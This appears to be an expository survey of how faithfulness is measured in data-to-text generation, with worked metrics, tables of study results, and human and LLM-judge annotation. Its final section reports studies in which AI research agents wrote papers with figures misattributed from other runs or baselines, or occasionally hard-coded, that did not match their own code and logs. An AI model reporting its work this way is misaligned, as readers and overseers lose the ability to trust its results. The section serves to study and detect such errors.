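| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0 |

The false sentence scores higher on every metric. The true sentence has a BLEU score of zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Researchers usually compute BLEU over a whole test set, which avoids such zeros, but rewording still lowers the score more than swapping a number does.

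Results from the ToTTo dataset show the same weakness on a larger scale. Parikh and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in their pretraining text. On unfamiliar kinds of table, the two versions had nearly equal BLEU scores, 34.8 and 35.1, but human judges found 74.2% of the first version's sentences faithful and 66.6% of the second's.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

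BERTScore is designed to allow for rewording. It uses a language model to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word's meaning in context, and pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text. The score is based on the average similarity of these pairs.

Similarity scores work poorly for figures. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a similarity of 0.97 between "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20%. In sentences beginning "Revenue increased by…", 4% scored as more similar to 40% (0.976) than to 3.56% (0.964). The model splits "3.56" into three pieces, whereas "4" and "40" are single pieces that look alike.

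The researchers then altered numbers in thousands of financial sentences. For small, rule-based changes, such as adding a decimal or shifting a date, BERTScore ranked the closest variant above the most distant one 83.1% of the time. When they compared changes across different sentences, it ranked them correctly only 48.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. The second test is rather harsh because it measures absolute distance, so it counts a change from $1,000 to $1,010 as larger than one from $2 to $5. A version of the model trained on financial text did no better.

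### PARENT: checking the table as well

Faults in the references also make reference-based metrics less reliable. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) found that 62% of the references in WikiBio, a dataset of biographical tables and sentences, contained information that wasn't in the table. One reference places the drummer Michael Dahlquist in the band Silkworm, which his table doesn't mention. BLEU gave 0.79 to a false sentence that put him in the Grateful Dead and only 0.73 to a correct one that said he was from Seattle.

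Their metric, PARENT, compares the generated text with both the reference and the table. It first estimates how well the table supports each n-gram *g*. In the simpler of two versions, this is just the share of its words that occur anywhere in the table:

*w*(*g*) = words of *g* found in the table / words in *g*

For each length *n*, precision gives an n-gram full credit if it is in the reference and partial credit if the table supports it:

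precisionₙ = Σ *c*(*g*) × [*p*(*g*) + (1 − *p*(*g*)) × *w*(*g*)] / Σ *c*(*g*)

The sums run over the n-grams *g* of the generated text. *c*(*g*) is the number of times *g* occurs in the text, and *p*(*g*) is the share of those occurrences that the reference matches.

Recall against the reference gives little weight to phrases that the table doesn't support, so a text loses nothing by leaving out Silkworm:

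recallₙ(reference) = Σ *m*(*g*) × *w*(*g*) / Σ *r*(*g*) × *w*(*g*)

These sums run over the n-grams of the reference. *r*(*g*) is how often *g* occurs there, and *m*(*g*) is how many of those occurrences the generated text matches. PARENT takes the geometric average of each measure over lengths one to four, as BLEU does. Recall against the table is the average share of each table value that appears in the text:

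recall(table) = (1/*K*) × Σ LCS(value, text) / length(value)

*K* is the number of values, and LCS is the length of the longest series of words shared in the same order. The two recalls combine as

recall = recall(reference)^(1−*λ*) × recall(table)^*λ*

where *λ* sets the weight of the table. By default, 1 − *λ* is the reference's own recall against the table. The final score is the F1 of precision and recall.

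For the swapped sentence, we use North's two rows, without the costs, as the table. The run "412 visits" is not in the reference, but both words are in the table, so it gets full credit.

| Length of run | Precision | Recall against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 words | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 3 words | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 4 words | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Geometric average | 0.84 | 0.45 |

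The text mentions five of the six table values, all but "Q1", so recall against the table is 0.83. The reference also mentions five of the six, which makes *λ* 1/6 and the combined recall 0.50. The final score is 0.63.

The true, reworded sentence scores 0.01 because it shares no run of three or four words with the reference, and PARENT replaces the resulting zeros with 0.00001 before averaging. A second reference with similar wording would raise its score, since PARENT takes the best score over all references. But *w*(*g*) would still test only whether a word appears somewhere in the table. A correct total such as 1,386 also gets no credit from the table.

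PARENT does much better at ranking whole systems. Dhingra and colleagues had people compare 8,800 pairs of texts and measured the correlation between each metric's ranking of systems and the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Metric | Four different kinds of system | Thirteen settings of one system |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.52 | −0.59 |
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| PARENT | 0.91 | 0.76 |

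A developer who chose the setting with the best ROUGE score would tend to get a worse system. On single pairs of texts, even the better version of PARENT agreed with human judges only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The judges also considered naturalness and informativeness, so none of these figures measures agreement on faithfulness alone.

### Entailment scoring

A more direct approach is to ask whether the text follows from the table. Entailment classifiers take two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimate the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, applied such a classifier in both directions:

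- To find additions, they used the data as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis.
- To find omissions, they used the text as the premise and tested each fact in the data separately.

The classifier accepts only sentences as input, so the method first puts each fact into a simple template, such as "Blue Spice is a pub". In one example, the data describe Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The classifier gave a probability of 0.97 that the text states the location, but only 0.04 that it states that Blue Spice is a pub. It then gave a probability of only 0.11 that the data support the whole sentence, because they don't mention children. The method therefore reported one omission and one addition.

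On restaurant descriptions, the metric's results matched those of a hand-written checking program 93.3% of the time. Its accuracy seems to depend on the wording. Measured against expert labels, it correctly classified 97.8% of one system's outputs but only 70.0% of human-written texts, whose wording varies more. It also failed to match "less than £20" with "cheap".

Longer documents are harder to score automatically. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), the best of three entailment scores correlated at only 0.30 with human ratings of faithfulness across 51 summaries of clinical trials. The entailment classifier did not reliably catch plausible claims that had no basis in the source.

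An entailment score measures faithfulness to the source only if the source is the premise. Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, note that evaluators often use the human-written reference as the premise. A generated text can then score higher for repeating information that is in the reference but not in the source. Mahapatra and Garain also used a metric that compares only the names of people, places and organizations, which would miss every numerical error in the clinic sentences.

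### Measuring additions and omissions

A single yes or no for the whole text doesn't show how much of it is wrong. Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent (2025), in *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning*, trained an entailment model to estimate two proportions:

precision = correct facts in the text / all facts in the text

recall = correct facts in the text / all facts in the data

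Additions lower precision, and omissions lower recall. In one example, the data give the astronaut Alan Bean's date of birth, place of birth and university. A text that mentions his birthplace and the Apollo 12 mission has a precision of 1/2, because the data don't include the mission, and a recall of 1/3.

The model was trained on 1.77 million examples in six languages, which the researchers made by adding, removing or altering facts in matching pairs of data and text. On 50 English examples, its estimates correlated with human ratings at 0.68 for precision and 0.63 for recall. For Maltese, the correlations were only 0.38 and 0.30. The researchers argue that entailment models need this extra training, partly because the scores of a model without it did not agree with those of BLEU and similar metrics. That is weak evidence, because BLEU is a poor measure of faithfulness. Their comparison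 with human ratings is more convincing, although the model without the extra training did equally well in Russian.

Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, went a step further and trained models to label each fact as correct, incorrect, omitted or extra:

precision = correct / (correct + extra + incorrect)

recall = correct / (correct + omitted + incorrect)

An incorrect fact lowers both precision and recall. The swapped sentence makes one claim about each quarter, and both are wrong, so with accurate labels both scores would be 0.

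Extra facts are the hardest to find because they have no counterpart in the data. The table gives F1 scores for finding each kind of error in descriptions based on the WebNLG dataset.

| Model | Extra | Omitted | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, with instructions only | 18.0 | 81.7 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained for the task | 81.3 | 96.8 | 97.1 |

The trained model had an advantage because the researchers planted errors in the test data in the same way as in its training data. It had also learned WebNLG's names for relations, which probably helped it write out extra facts in the expected form. In a manual check of 180 artificial examples, about 14% contained additional, unlabelled errors.

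Training can also make a metric more sensitive to swaps. *Neural Embeddings for Text and Knowledge Graphs* (Gardent, 2026) describes a metric whose training data includes reversed facts, such as Samuel Beckett being larger than the wrestler André the Giant.

### When BLEU rises and entailment falls

Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, found that the two kinds of metric could move in opposite directions, which suggests that they measure different things. They studied LLaDA, a diffusion model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. It described 500 ToTTo tables, with between zero and ten worked examples in its prompt. The study measured entailment as the average probability that the table entails the description.

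| Examples in the prompt | BLEU | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 20.7 | 0.57 |

Increasing the number of examples from zero to five nearly doubled BLEU, while entailment fell by a third. Extra training on ToTTo produced the highest BLEU in the study, 24.2, but an entailment score of only 0.36.

The most likely explanation is that the examples taught LLaDA to imitate the references, including details that its input lacked. The researchers kept only the highlighted cells of each table, but Parikh and colleagues found that 82 of the 100 ToTTo sentences they examined required the title of the Wikipedia page. One input contained a year, the film *Kids in Love* and the role of Evelyn, and the reference also named the actress, Alma Jodorowsky. Her name was not in the cells, and LLaDA wrote "Maisie Williams". A sentence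 with the wrong name can still share most of its words with the reference, which raises its BLEU score.

The researchers also sorted 30 outputs from each of four models by hand. These are the results with three examples in the prompt:

| Model | BLEU | Entailment | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.9 | 0.30 | 0% |
| GPT-Neo | 4.0 | 0.31 | 0% |
| LLaDA | 21.8 | 0.62 | 47% |
| LLaDA with extra training | 23.3 | 0.53 | 27% |

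Entailment ranked the two versions of LLaDA in the same order as the human check, while BLEU reversed the order. With 30 outputs each, the difference between 47% and 27% could be chance. The percentages for the categories of error are hard to interpret because they add up to between 64% and 120% per model. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is about a seventieth of LLaDA's size, so the study shows little about whether diffusion models are more faithful than ordinary ones of similar quality.

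The entailment scores also need some caution. GPT-2 averaged 0.30 although none of its 30 checked outputs was faithful, so the score isn't the share of faithful sentences. When LLaDA invented an actor for a film whose input named none, the classifier correctly rejected the sentence, but it put the probability of a contradiction above 0.999, even though a table that names no actor can't contradict a claim about one.

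### Which metrics agree with people

*Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation* (Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 methods with human ratings of how well texts matched their data. It used 100 examples from the 2017 WebNLG competition and 100 new ones that no model could have seen in training. Each method compared the text directly with the input facts, without a human-written reference. The facts were either in their raw form or given after a program had replaced symbols such as vertical bars with spaces.

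The table shows the correlation with human ratings for one or two methods of each kind. Sentence-BERT compares embeddings of whole sentences, BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings, and the last row uses the average rating of three language models.

| Method | 2017, raw | 2017, cleaned | New, raw | New, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
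| BERTScore F1 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Sentence-BERT (cosine) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| BLEURT | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Three language models | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Metrics that count shared words did badly on both sets. The leading metrics are too close to rank, because with 100 examples a measured correlation of 0.73 with human ratings is compatible with a true value between about 0.63 and 0.81. Even a metric with a correlation of 0.73 accounts for only about half of the variation in those ratings.

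Cleaning the input nearly halved the language models' correlation on the 2017 set but made no difference on the new set. Huidrom and colleagues suspect the models were trained on the 2017 data and recognized its original format, but they did not test this.

These results may not apply to reports full of numbers, because the test facts described people and cities. BERTScore's respectable 0.67 on the new set is weak evidence that it would detect 20% written in place of 2%. The comparison also did not include two-way entailment scoring.

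### The five false sentences

The table below applies the main kinds of metric to the five false sentences about the clinics. ROUGE-1 and PARENT each use the corrected sentence as the reference, and the PARENT column shows only single-word precision. Both ignore punctuation and dollar signs. The last two columns show expected results based on how the methods work, not test results.

| Error | Presence check | ROUGE-1 F1 | PARENT precision | Entailment, table as premise | Labelling each fact |
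|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record (275 visits) | Missed | 0.83 | 1.00 | Probably detected | Detected as incorrect |
| Wrong aggregate (1,286 visits) | Detected, but 1,386 would fail too | 0.86 | 0.86 | Only if the classifier adds up four rows | Flagged as extra, but so is 1,386 |
| Wrong unit ($318) | Fails, but so would "$318 thousand" | 0.91 | 1.00 | Only if it adds up the costs and applies the header's unit | Flagged as extra, but so is "$318 thousand" |
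| Wrong period ($103 thousand) | Missed | 0.86 | 1.00 | Only if it adds North's two quarters | Flagged as extra, but so is $199 thousand |
| Omission (South Q2) | Missed | 0.88 | 0.93 | Only if it counts the rows | Detected as omitted |

All five false sentences have a higher ROUGE-1 score than the true, reworded sentence about North, which scored 0.67. The source-grounded methods do better with single cells but have trouble with calculated figures. One remedy is to compute totals such as 1,386 first and add them to the data, so that they can be checked like any other value. Eida and colleagues avoided the problem by running code on the table. NumTrace's separate value and binding checks target errors like the $103 thousand figure.

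## Human annotators and language models as judges

Researchers test automatic metrics against human judgments, so the quality of those judgments matters. A single score doesn't show which words are wrong, so some researchers ask people, or more recently language models, to mark each error in the text.

### Marking errors in basketball reports

In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) describe a procedure in which three annotators read a report separately. Each marks every false word or phrase, assigns it to a category and supplies a correction. The researchers then keep the majority view. The examples below come from a report about a game between the Memphis Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns. The researchers assembled the report from the output of several systems.

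| Category | Claim in the report | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect number | The Grizzlies scored 59 points in the first half | They scored 46 |
| Incorrect name | The game took place on Monday | It was on Wednesday |
| Incorrect word | The Grizzlies "out-scored" the Suns in the first half | The Suns scored more |
| Context error | Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points, in a passage about the Grizzlies | Thomas played for the Suns |
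| Not checkable | Thomas is averaging 19 points so far this season | The sources don't give averages up to a particular date |
| Other | – | A last resort |

Some errors have more than one possible correction. If a report credits Lou Williams with Solomon Hill's 30 points and 6 rebounds, either both numbers are wrong or the name is. Annotators choose the correction with the fewest changes, which in this case is to change the name. That rule doesn't determine how to correct "North had 275 visits in Q1", because changing either the clinic or the number alone would fix it.

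The procedure measures whether claims are true, not whether they are faithful to the data. If a system invents the Suns' next opponent and happens to be right, the annotators don't mark an error.

Thomson and Reiter tried the procedure on 21 reports from three neural systems. The reports averaged 289 words and contained 418 errors in total, or about 20 each, including 184 wrong numbers and 105 wrong names. Checking one report cost about $30 in payments and fees and took half an hour of a researcher's time. Of the 18 people who attempted the qualifying test for annotators, ten made no effort and only four passed.

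Agreement on the type of error was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers calculated kappa after correcting annotations that broke their guidelines. Annotators found it harder to spot errors than to classify them. For 117 of the 418 errors, one of the three annotators marked nothing, in most cases apparently because they missed the error.

The marked reports also provided a test for the extraction program that Wiseman and colleagues had used to compare neural systems with a template. An extended version of the program found only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names, and it could not detect other kinds of error. A system can therefore get a high score from the program and still make many mistakes.

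*Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation* (Reiter and Thomson, 2020) proposed a competition to find cheaper ways to evaluate accuracy. The organizers had annotators mark 90 basketball reports in the same way for the competition, which is described in *Generation Challenges* (2021).

### Fifteen systems on WebNLG

*Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems* (Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi, 2024) compares three rule-based systems, ten neural networks trained for the task and two general language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. The systems described sets of one to seven facts from WebNLG. Fifteen annotators marked additions and repetitions in the output text, but marked omissions in the input, because a missing fact leaves no words in the output to mark.

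The researchers sampled 30 texts per system. These are the average numbers of errors in 30 texts:

| Type of system | Omissions | Additions | Repetitions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 13.0 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 32.0 |
| Trained neural network | 21.3 | 19.6 | 2.1 | 43.0 |
| General language model | 18.5 | 29.0 | 0.5 | 48.0 |

The rule-based systems made the fewest errors on average, but most of their lead over the trained networks is due to two weak networks. Without those two, the trained networks average 35 errors, and one made 25, the fewest of any system. The two general language models stood out for adding material, but they date from 2023, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

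The study has no category for facts that the text states wrongly. A wrong figure, as in "North had 275 visits in Q1", counts as neither an omission nor an addition under its definitions, so these totals leave out some of the most serious errors. Only one person marked each text, so the study also could not measure agreement between annotators.

### Fresh data and the open models of 2023

Language models may have seen WebNLG and other public test sets during training. To avoid this, *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (Kasner and Dušek, 2024) used new data downloaded from public sources between November 2023 and January 2024. Models were asked to write weather forecasts, phone descriptions, ice hockey reports, captions for health statistics and descriptions of Wikidata entries, with 100 test inputs for each. Crowdworkers and GPT-4 then separately marked errors in the texts.

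| Model | Texts with an error, according to people | Texts with an error, according to GPT-4 | Errors per text, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.6% | 94.0% | 3.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.2% | 93.0% | 3.85 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75.6% | 89.4% | 2.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.6% | 75.8% | 1.39 |

On average, people found at least one error in just over 80% of the open models' texts. The kind of error depended on the data. The most common error in the short Wikidata descriptions was an added claim that nobody could check. The long weather forecasts averaged more than eight errors each.

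These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) gave newer models the same test inputs and used GPT-5.1 to mark the errors. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, averaged 0.57 errors per text, whereas GPT-4 had found an average of 2.42 in GPT-3.5's texts. The published averages imply that at most 56% of GPT-4.1's texts contained an error. Model size still mattered, as the small Qwen3-1.7B averaged 2.3 errors per text.

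The change of judge could account for part of the improvement. GPT-5.1 was also grading a model from the same company, and Kasner and Dušek had excluded GPT-4 from their comparison because language models tend to favour their own output.

Error rates from different studies are even harder to compare:

| Texts | What counts as an error | Average per text |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball reports of about 289 words | Anything false or impossible to check | About 20 |
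| Descriptions of one to seven WebNLG facts | Omissions, additions and repetitions, but not wrong values | 1.4 |
| One-paragraph texts from fresh data, open 7B models | Contradictions, unverifiable or misleading claims and poor style, but not omissions | 2.6 to 3.9 |

Length affects the share of texts with at least one error especially strongly. Each sentence adds a small chance of error, so longer texts can look far worse even if their sentences are just as reliable.

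### Swapped and invented facts

Even when the data are fresh, a model may have learned the answer in training. If the data include Barack Obama's birth year, 1961, the model can write it correctly without using them.

The 2024 GEM competition, named after an initiative on evaluating generated text, tested for this with three versions of each input. According to GEM's *Shared Task* page, the organizers replaced the entities in the real facts with others of the same class, such as one person with another, and then made a third version with invented entities. Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, give these examples:

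| Version | Input | What memory would do |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Barack Obama, birth year, 1961 | Supply the same answer |
| Swapped | Lady Gaga, birth year, 1961 | Supply 1986, which contradicts the data |
| Invented | Wonyer Lator, birth year, 4397 | Supply nothing |

When the input swaps in a different birth year for Lady Gaga, a text that gives the true year, 1986, is unfaithful and shows that the model wrote from memory. The version with invented facts helps to separate this problem from general difficulty with unfamiliar input. If a model does well on invented facts but badly on swapped ones, memory is the likely cause.

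People scored each English text from 1 to 7 on whether it contained only information from the data:

| System | Method | Real | Swapped | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Rules and Mixtral 8x7B | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Rules and Mistral 7B | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Mistral 7B | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 |
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |
| OSU-CompLing | Llama 2 7B | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |
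| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules and a small T5 model | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

The five systems with a neural component scored between 0.28 and 0.57 points lower on swapped facts. The sixth system used only rules, so it had no learned knowledge of the world, and it scored 0.08 points lower.

SaarLST's scores fit the memory explanation best, because they almost recovered on invented facts. DipInfo-UniTo and OSU-CompLing scored even worse on invented facts than on swapped ones, so unfamiliar names must have caused some of their low scores. Average scores can't establish whether memory caused the errors. Counting how often a text gave the true fact instead of the supplied one would be more direct evidence.

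### Scores from people and from language models

Sedoc and colleagues also had four language models, including o3-mini and GPT-4o mini, score the same texts with the same instructions. The models ranked the systems much as people did. For English, the rank correlation was 0.94 for omissions, additions and fluency, and 0.89 for grammar. With only six systems, 0.94 means one neighbouring pair swapped places. For omissions, that pair was DipInfo-UniTo and RDFpyrealb, whose human scores differed by 0.01.

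The language models gave much higher scores than people did. People gave SaarLST an average of 5.89 and OSU-CompLing 4.73 for including all the information in the data, while the models gave them 6.85 and 6.19. The models often awarded the maximum of 7, which left less room to separate good systems from mediocre ones. An average of 6.19 from the models doesn't mean that the texts were nearly complete.

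Agreement was also weaker on individual texts, where most correlations between people and models were between 0.4 and 0.5. Correlations of that size may be enough to choose between two systems after hundreds of texts, but they are a poor basis for approving a single report.

When language models and people disagree, the model isn't always wrong. People's accuracy scores correlated with their fluency scores much more strongly than the models' did. RDFpyrealb produced the clumsiest English, and people rated its accuracy lower, relative to other systems, than the language models did, so people may have marked it down for its style.

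### Language models that mark the words

A language model can also mark each error, as human annotators do. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used 1,200 texts about weather, phones and football to compare six models with crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test.

The researchers measured agreement by how many characters the marks had in common. Precision is the average share of each of the model's marks that overlaps with a person's mark, and recall is the average share of each person's mark that overlaps with the model's. Two marks that identify the same error can therefore score low if their boundaries differ. For example, if a person marks "275 visits" in the false sentence about North and a model marks only "275", precision is 3/3 and recall is 3/10, so F1 is 0.46.

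| Model | F1, same category required | F1, any category |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.18 | 0.38 |

These figures are low, but the top three models mostly matched or exceeded the agreement between two crowdworkers. The models were also far cheaper. Marking 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with o3-mini.

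The researchers then checked samples of the marks and considered 49.5% of the models' marks fully correct, compared with 45% of the crowdworkers'. The models' sample included marks from a separate task on propaganda, and it drew equally on common and rare categories, so neither figure is a general accuracy rate. Still, if fewer than half of the sampled human marks were fully correct, low agreement with crowdworkers doesn't prove a model is a bad judge.

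Agreement improves as the unit of comparison gets larger. The first two rows below come from Kasner and Dušek, and their last column compares averages for whole subject areas. The last two rows come from Song and colleagues, and their last column compares averages for whole systems.

| Annotators compared | Individual words | Errors per text | Overall averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crowdworkers | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
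| Crowdworkers and GPT-4 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Three researchers | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

(The row for three researchers gives Krippendorff's alpha and the others give correlations, so small differences between them mean little.)

Averaging helps because two annotators can mark different words and still find about the same number of errors. In the 2024 study, crowdworkers and GPT-4 each marked about 21% of all words, but they agreed on only about 6%.

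The two newer models agreed with each other more than the three researchers did, though the models could be making the same mistakes. The researchers agreed well on how many incorrect facts each system produced, but hardly at all on which claims were misleading. A developer can therefore trust a count of incorrect facts more than a count of misleading claims.

Marking errors is difficult outside data-to-text generation too. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that people agreed on the position of translation errors with an F1 of at most 0.51, and that they usually agreed with each other more than with models. Qwen3.5-397B matched people's judgments of which passages were error-free better than people matched each other's, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did very badly at recognizing such passages.

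### Where LLM judges go wrong on tables

A language model acting as a judge can rely on the text it is grading instead of checking it against the table. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved a misread medal count until the researchers gave it the correct answer. Asking a judge to reason first doesn't necessarily help. When Kasner and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 to do so, it marked an average of 0.8 errors per text instead of 2.4, because it tended to dismiss an error once it had found an argument against marking it.

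Judges also mark errors where there are none. Some of the models that Kasner and colleagues tested marked rounded numbers as misleading, and some wrongly reported that the data contained no wind speeds. One model marked a passage as an error and then wrote in its explanation that the passage agreed with the data.

Song and colleagues told their judges not to count omissions, so a summary of the clinic table that read only "South had 301 visits in Q2" would receive a perfect score. To make sure that low error counts didn't simply reflect short, cautious texts, they had the same two judges separately rate how much of the data each text covered.

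It would be reasonable to expect judges to do worse on larger tables, since they have to find the same cells as the model that wrote the text, and models find cells less reliably in large tables. Direct evidence is thin, however. In the results from Song and colleagues, agreement between the two judges did not fall steadily as the input grew:

| Data | Average input length in tokens | Agreement on errors per text |
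|---|---|---|
| Wikidata entries | 122 | 0.56 |
| Ice hockey games | 335 | 0.72 |
| Phone specifications | 1,280 | 0.76 |
| Weather | 3,294 | 0.55 |
| Health statistics | 3,742 | 0.70 |

This comparison can't show whether the judges became less accurate, because two judges that overlook the same cell still agree. The subjects also differ in ways other than length. A better test would be to plant known errors in texts about small and large versions of the same table.

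Kasner and colleagues recommend giving a judge detailed guidelines that cover borderline cases such as rounding, and comparing its marks with a sample that experts have marked by hand. Other kinds of automatic checker need this kind of check too. The NumTrace scorer, for example, wrongly failed many of Claude's claims until its designers checked a sample.

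## Checking agents that report on data

A reader who doubts a sentence about the clinics can check the table, but someone who asks an AI agent for a report often can't check the data behind it. The agent opens the files, runs the analysis and delivers a few pages, and the data may be too large or too scattered to inspect. A manager can ask a human analyst where a figure came from, but Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that people who read an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files.

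Such a reader can still test whether the figures are possible and agree with each other. The GRIM test, used in psychology, flags averages that are impossible for the stated sample size. The average number of visits over the four rows of the clinic table must end in .00, .25, .50 or .75, so a reported average of 346.6 can't be right. Another tool, statcheck, recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a paper. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect.) Statcheck found at least one inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers it covered. But neither test would catch "North had 275 visits in Q1", because 275 is a possible number of visits.

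### How small error rates add up

If each of *n* figures in a report has the same chance *e* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong figure is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

For a report with 40 figures:

| Error rate per figure | Chance of at least one wrong figure | Average number of wrong figures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.04 |
| 1% | 33% | 0.4 |
| 5% | 87% | 2 |

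For a 95% chance that all 40 figures are right, the error rate would have to be about 0.13%, or one wrong figure in 780.

Spot checks help less than one might expect. If two of a report's 40 numbers are wrong, a reader who checks ten at random has only a 44% chance of finding at least one of the errors.

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose the 40 figures come from four queries, ten from each, and each query has a 5% chance of selecting the wrong rows. Then only 19% of reports contain an error, but each of those has at least ten wrong figures, and the average is still two per report. A reader who finds one wrong figure should check the others from the same query first.

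### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on 15 open research problems that scientists had proposed as follow-ups to their own papers. For each problem, each agent ran computational experiments and wrote a paper on the results. GPT-6 Astra, acting as an LLM judge, then compared each paper with the agent's code and logs. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed this integrity check. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the agents tested, and 11 of its 15 papers passed, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol and four for Claude Opus 5.5. None of the other six agents' papers passed.

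Commentators tend to describe such failures as fabrication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked whether that was accurate by tracing individual numbers to the agents' files. Two members of their team labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers:

| Label | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for something else | 47 |
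| Not found | No file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were in the agent's files but belonged to something else. The sample contained extra claims that an automatic checker had approved, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%, or about four in five. This is the same kind of error as "right number, wrong account" in the reports on company filings. Some examples:

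| What the paper reported | Where the number came from |
|---|---|
| The proposed method's error, 0.045 | A standard deviation from a different run |
| The proposed method's fidelity, 0.9992 | The baseline it was meant to beat |
| An average over three runs | A single run |
| A multiplier of 1.57 | A line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

A presence check is almost useless against such errors. It accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported claims, depending on the sample.

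The same weakness makes the four-in-five figure less certain. An agent's files contain so many numbers that an invented value will often match one by chance. When the researchers shifted each reported number slightly, so that it was certain to be wrong, 88% of the shifted values still matched something in the files, about the same as the share of unsupported numbers that the annotators found in the files. The match between 1.57 and a timing, for instance, could be a coincidence. The evidence for misattribution is stronger when the source is closely related to the claim, as when a paper credits the baseline's result to the new method.

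The judge's verdicts also suggest that open cheating was rare. The agents' work failed the criteria on whether the paper matched the code 52% of the time and those on whether numbers were traceable 38% of the time, but it failed those on hard-coded values 1% of the time.

### A checker that looks for the right source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program to find misattributed numbers by comparing the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. The program uses no language model and works in five steps.

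1. **Extract the claims.** The program collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It also records the nearby words or, for a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. **Collect the evidence.** It reads result files and logs but ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes. Each value keeps its labels, such as its column name and file path.
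3. **Match the values.** An entry matches if it rounds to the number in the paper. For percentages, 0.0804 also matches 8.04%.
4. **Compare the words.** If *C* is the set of words around the claim and *E* the set of words attached to the entry, the score is

   score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|)

The program keeps the best score among the matching entries, leaving out large blocks of raw data.
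5. **Try decoys.** The program repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the claim if the claim's score is at least 0.12. When there are ten decoys, the claim must also score higher than all of them.

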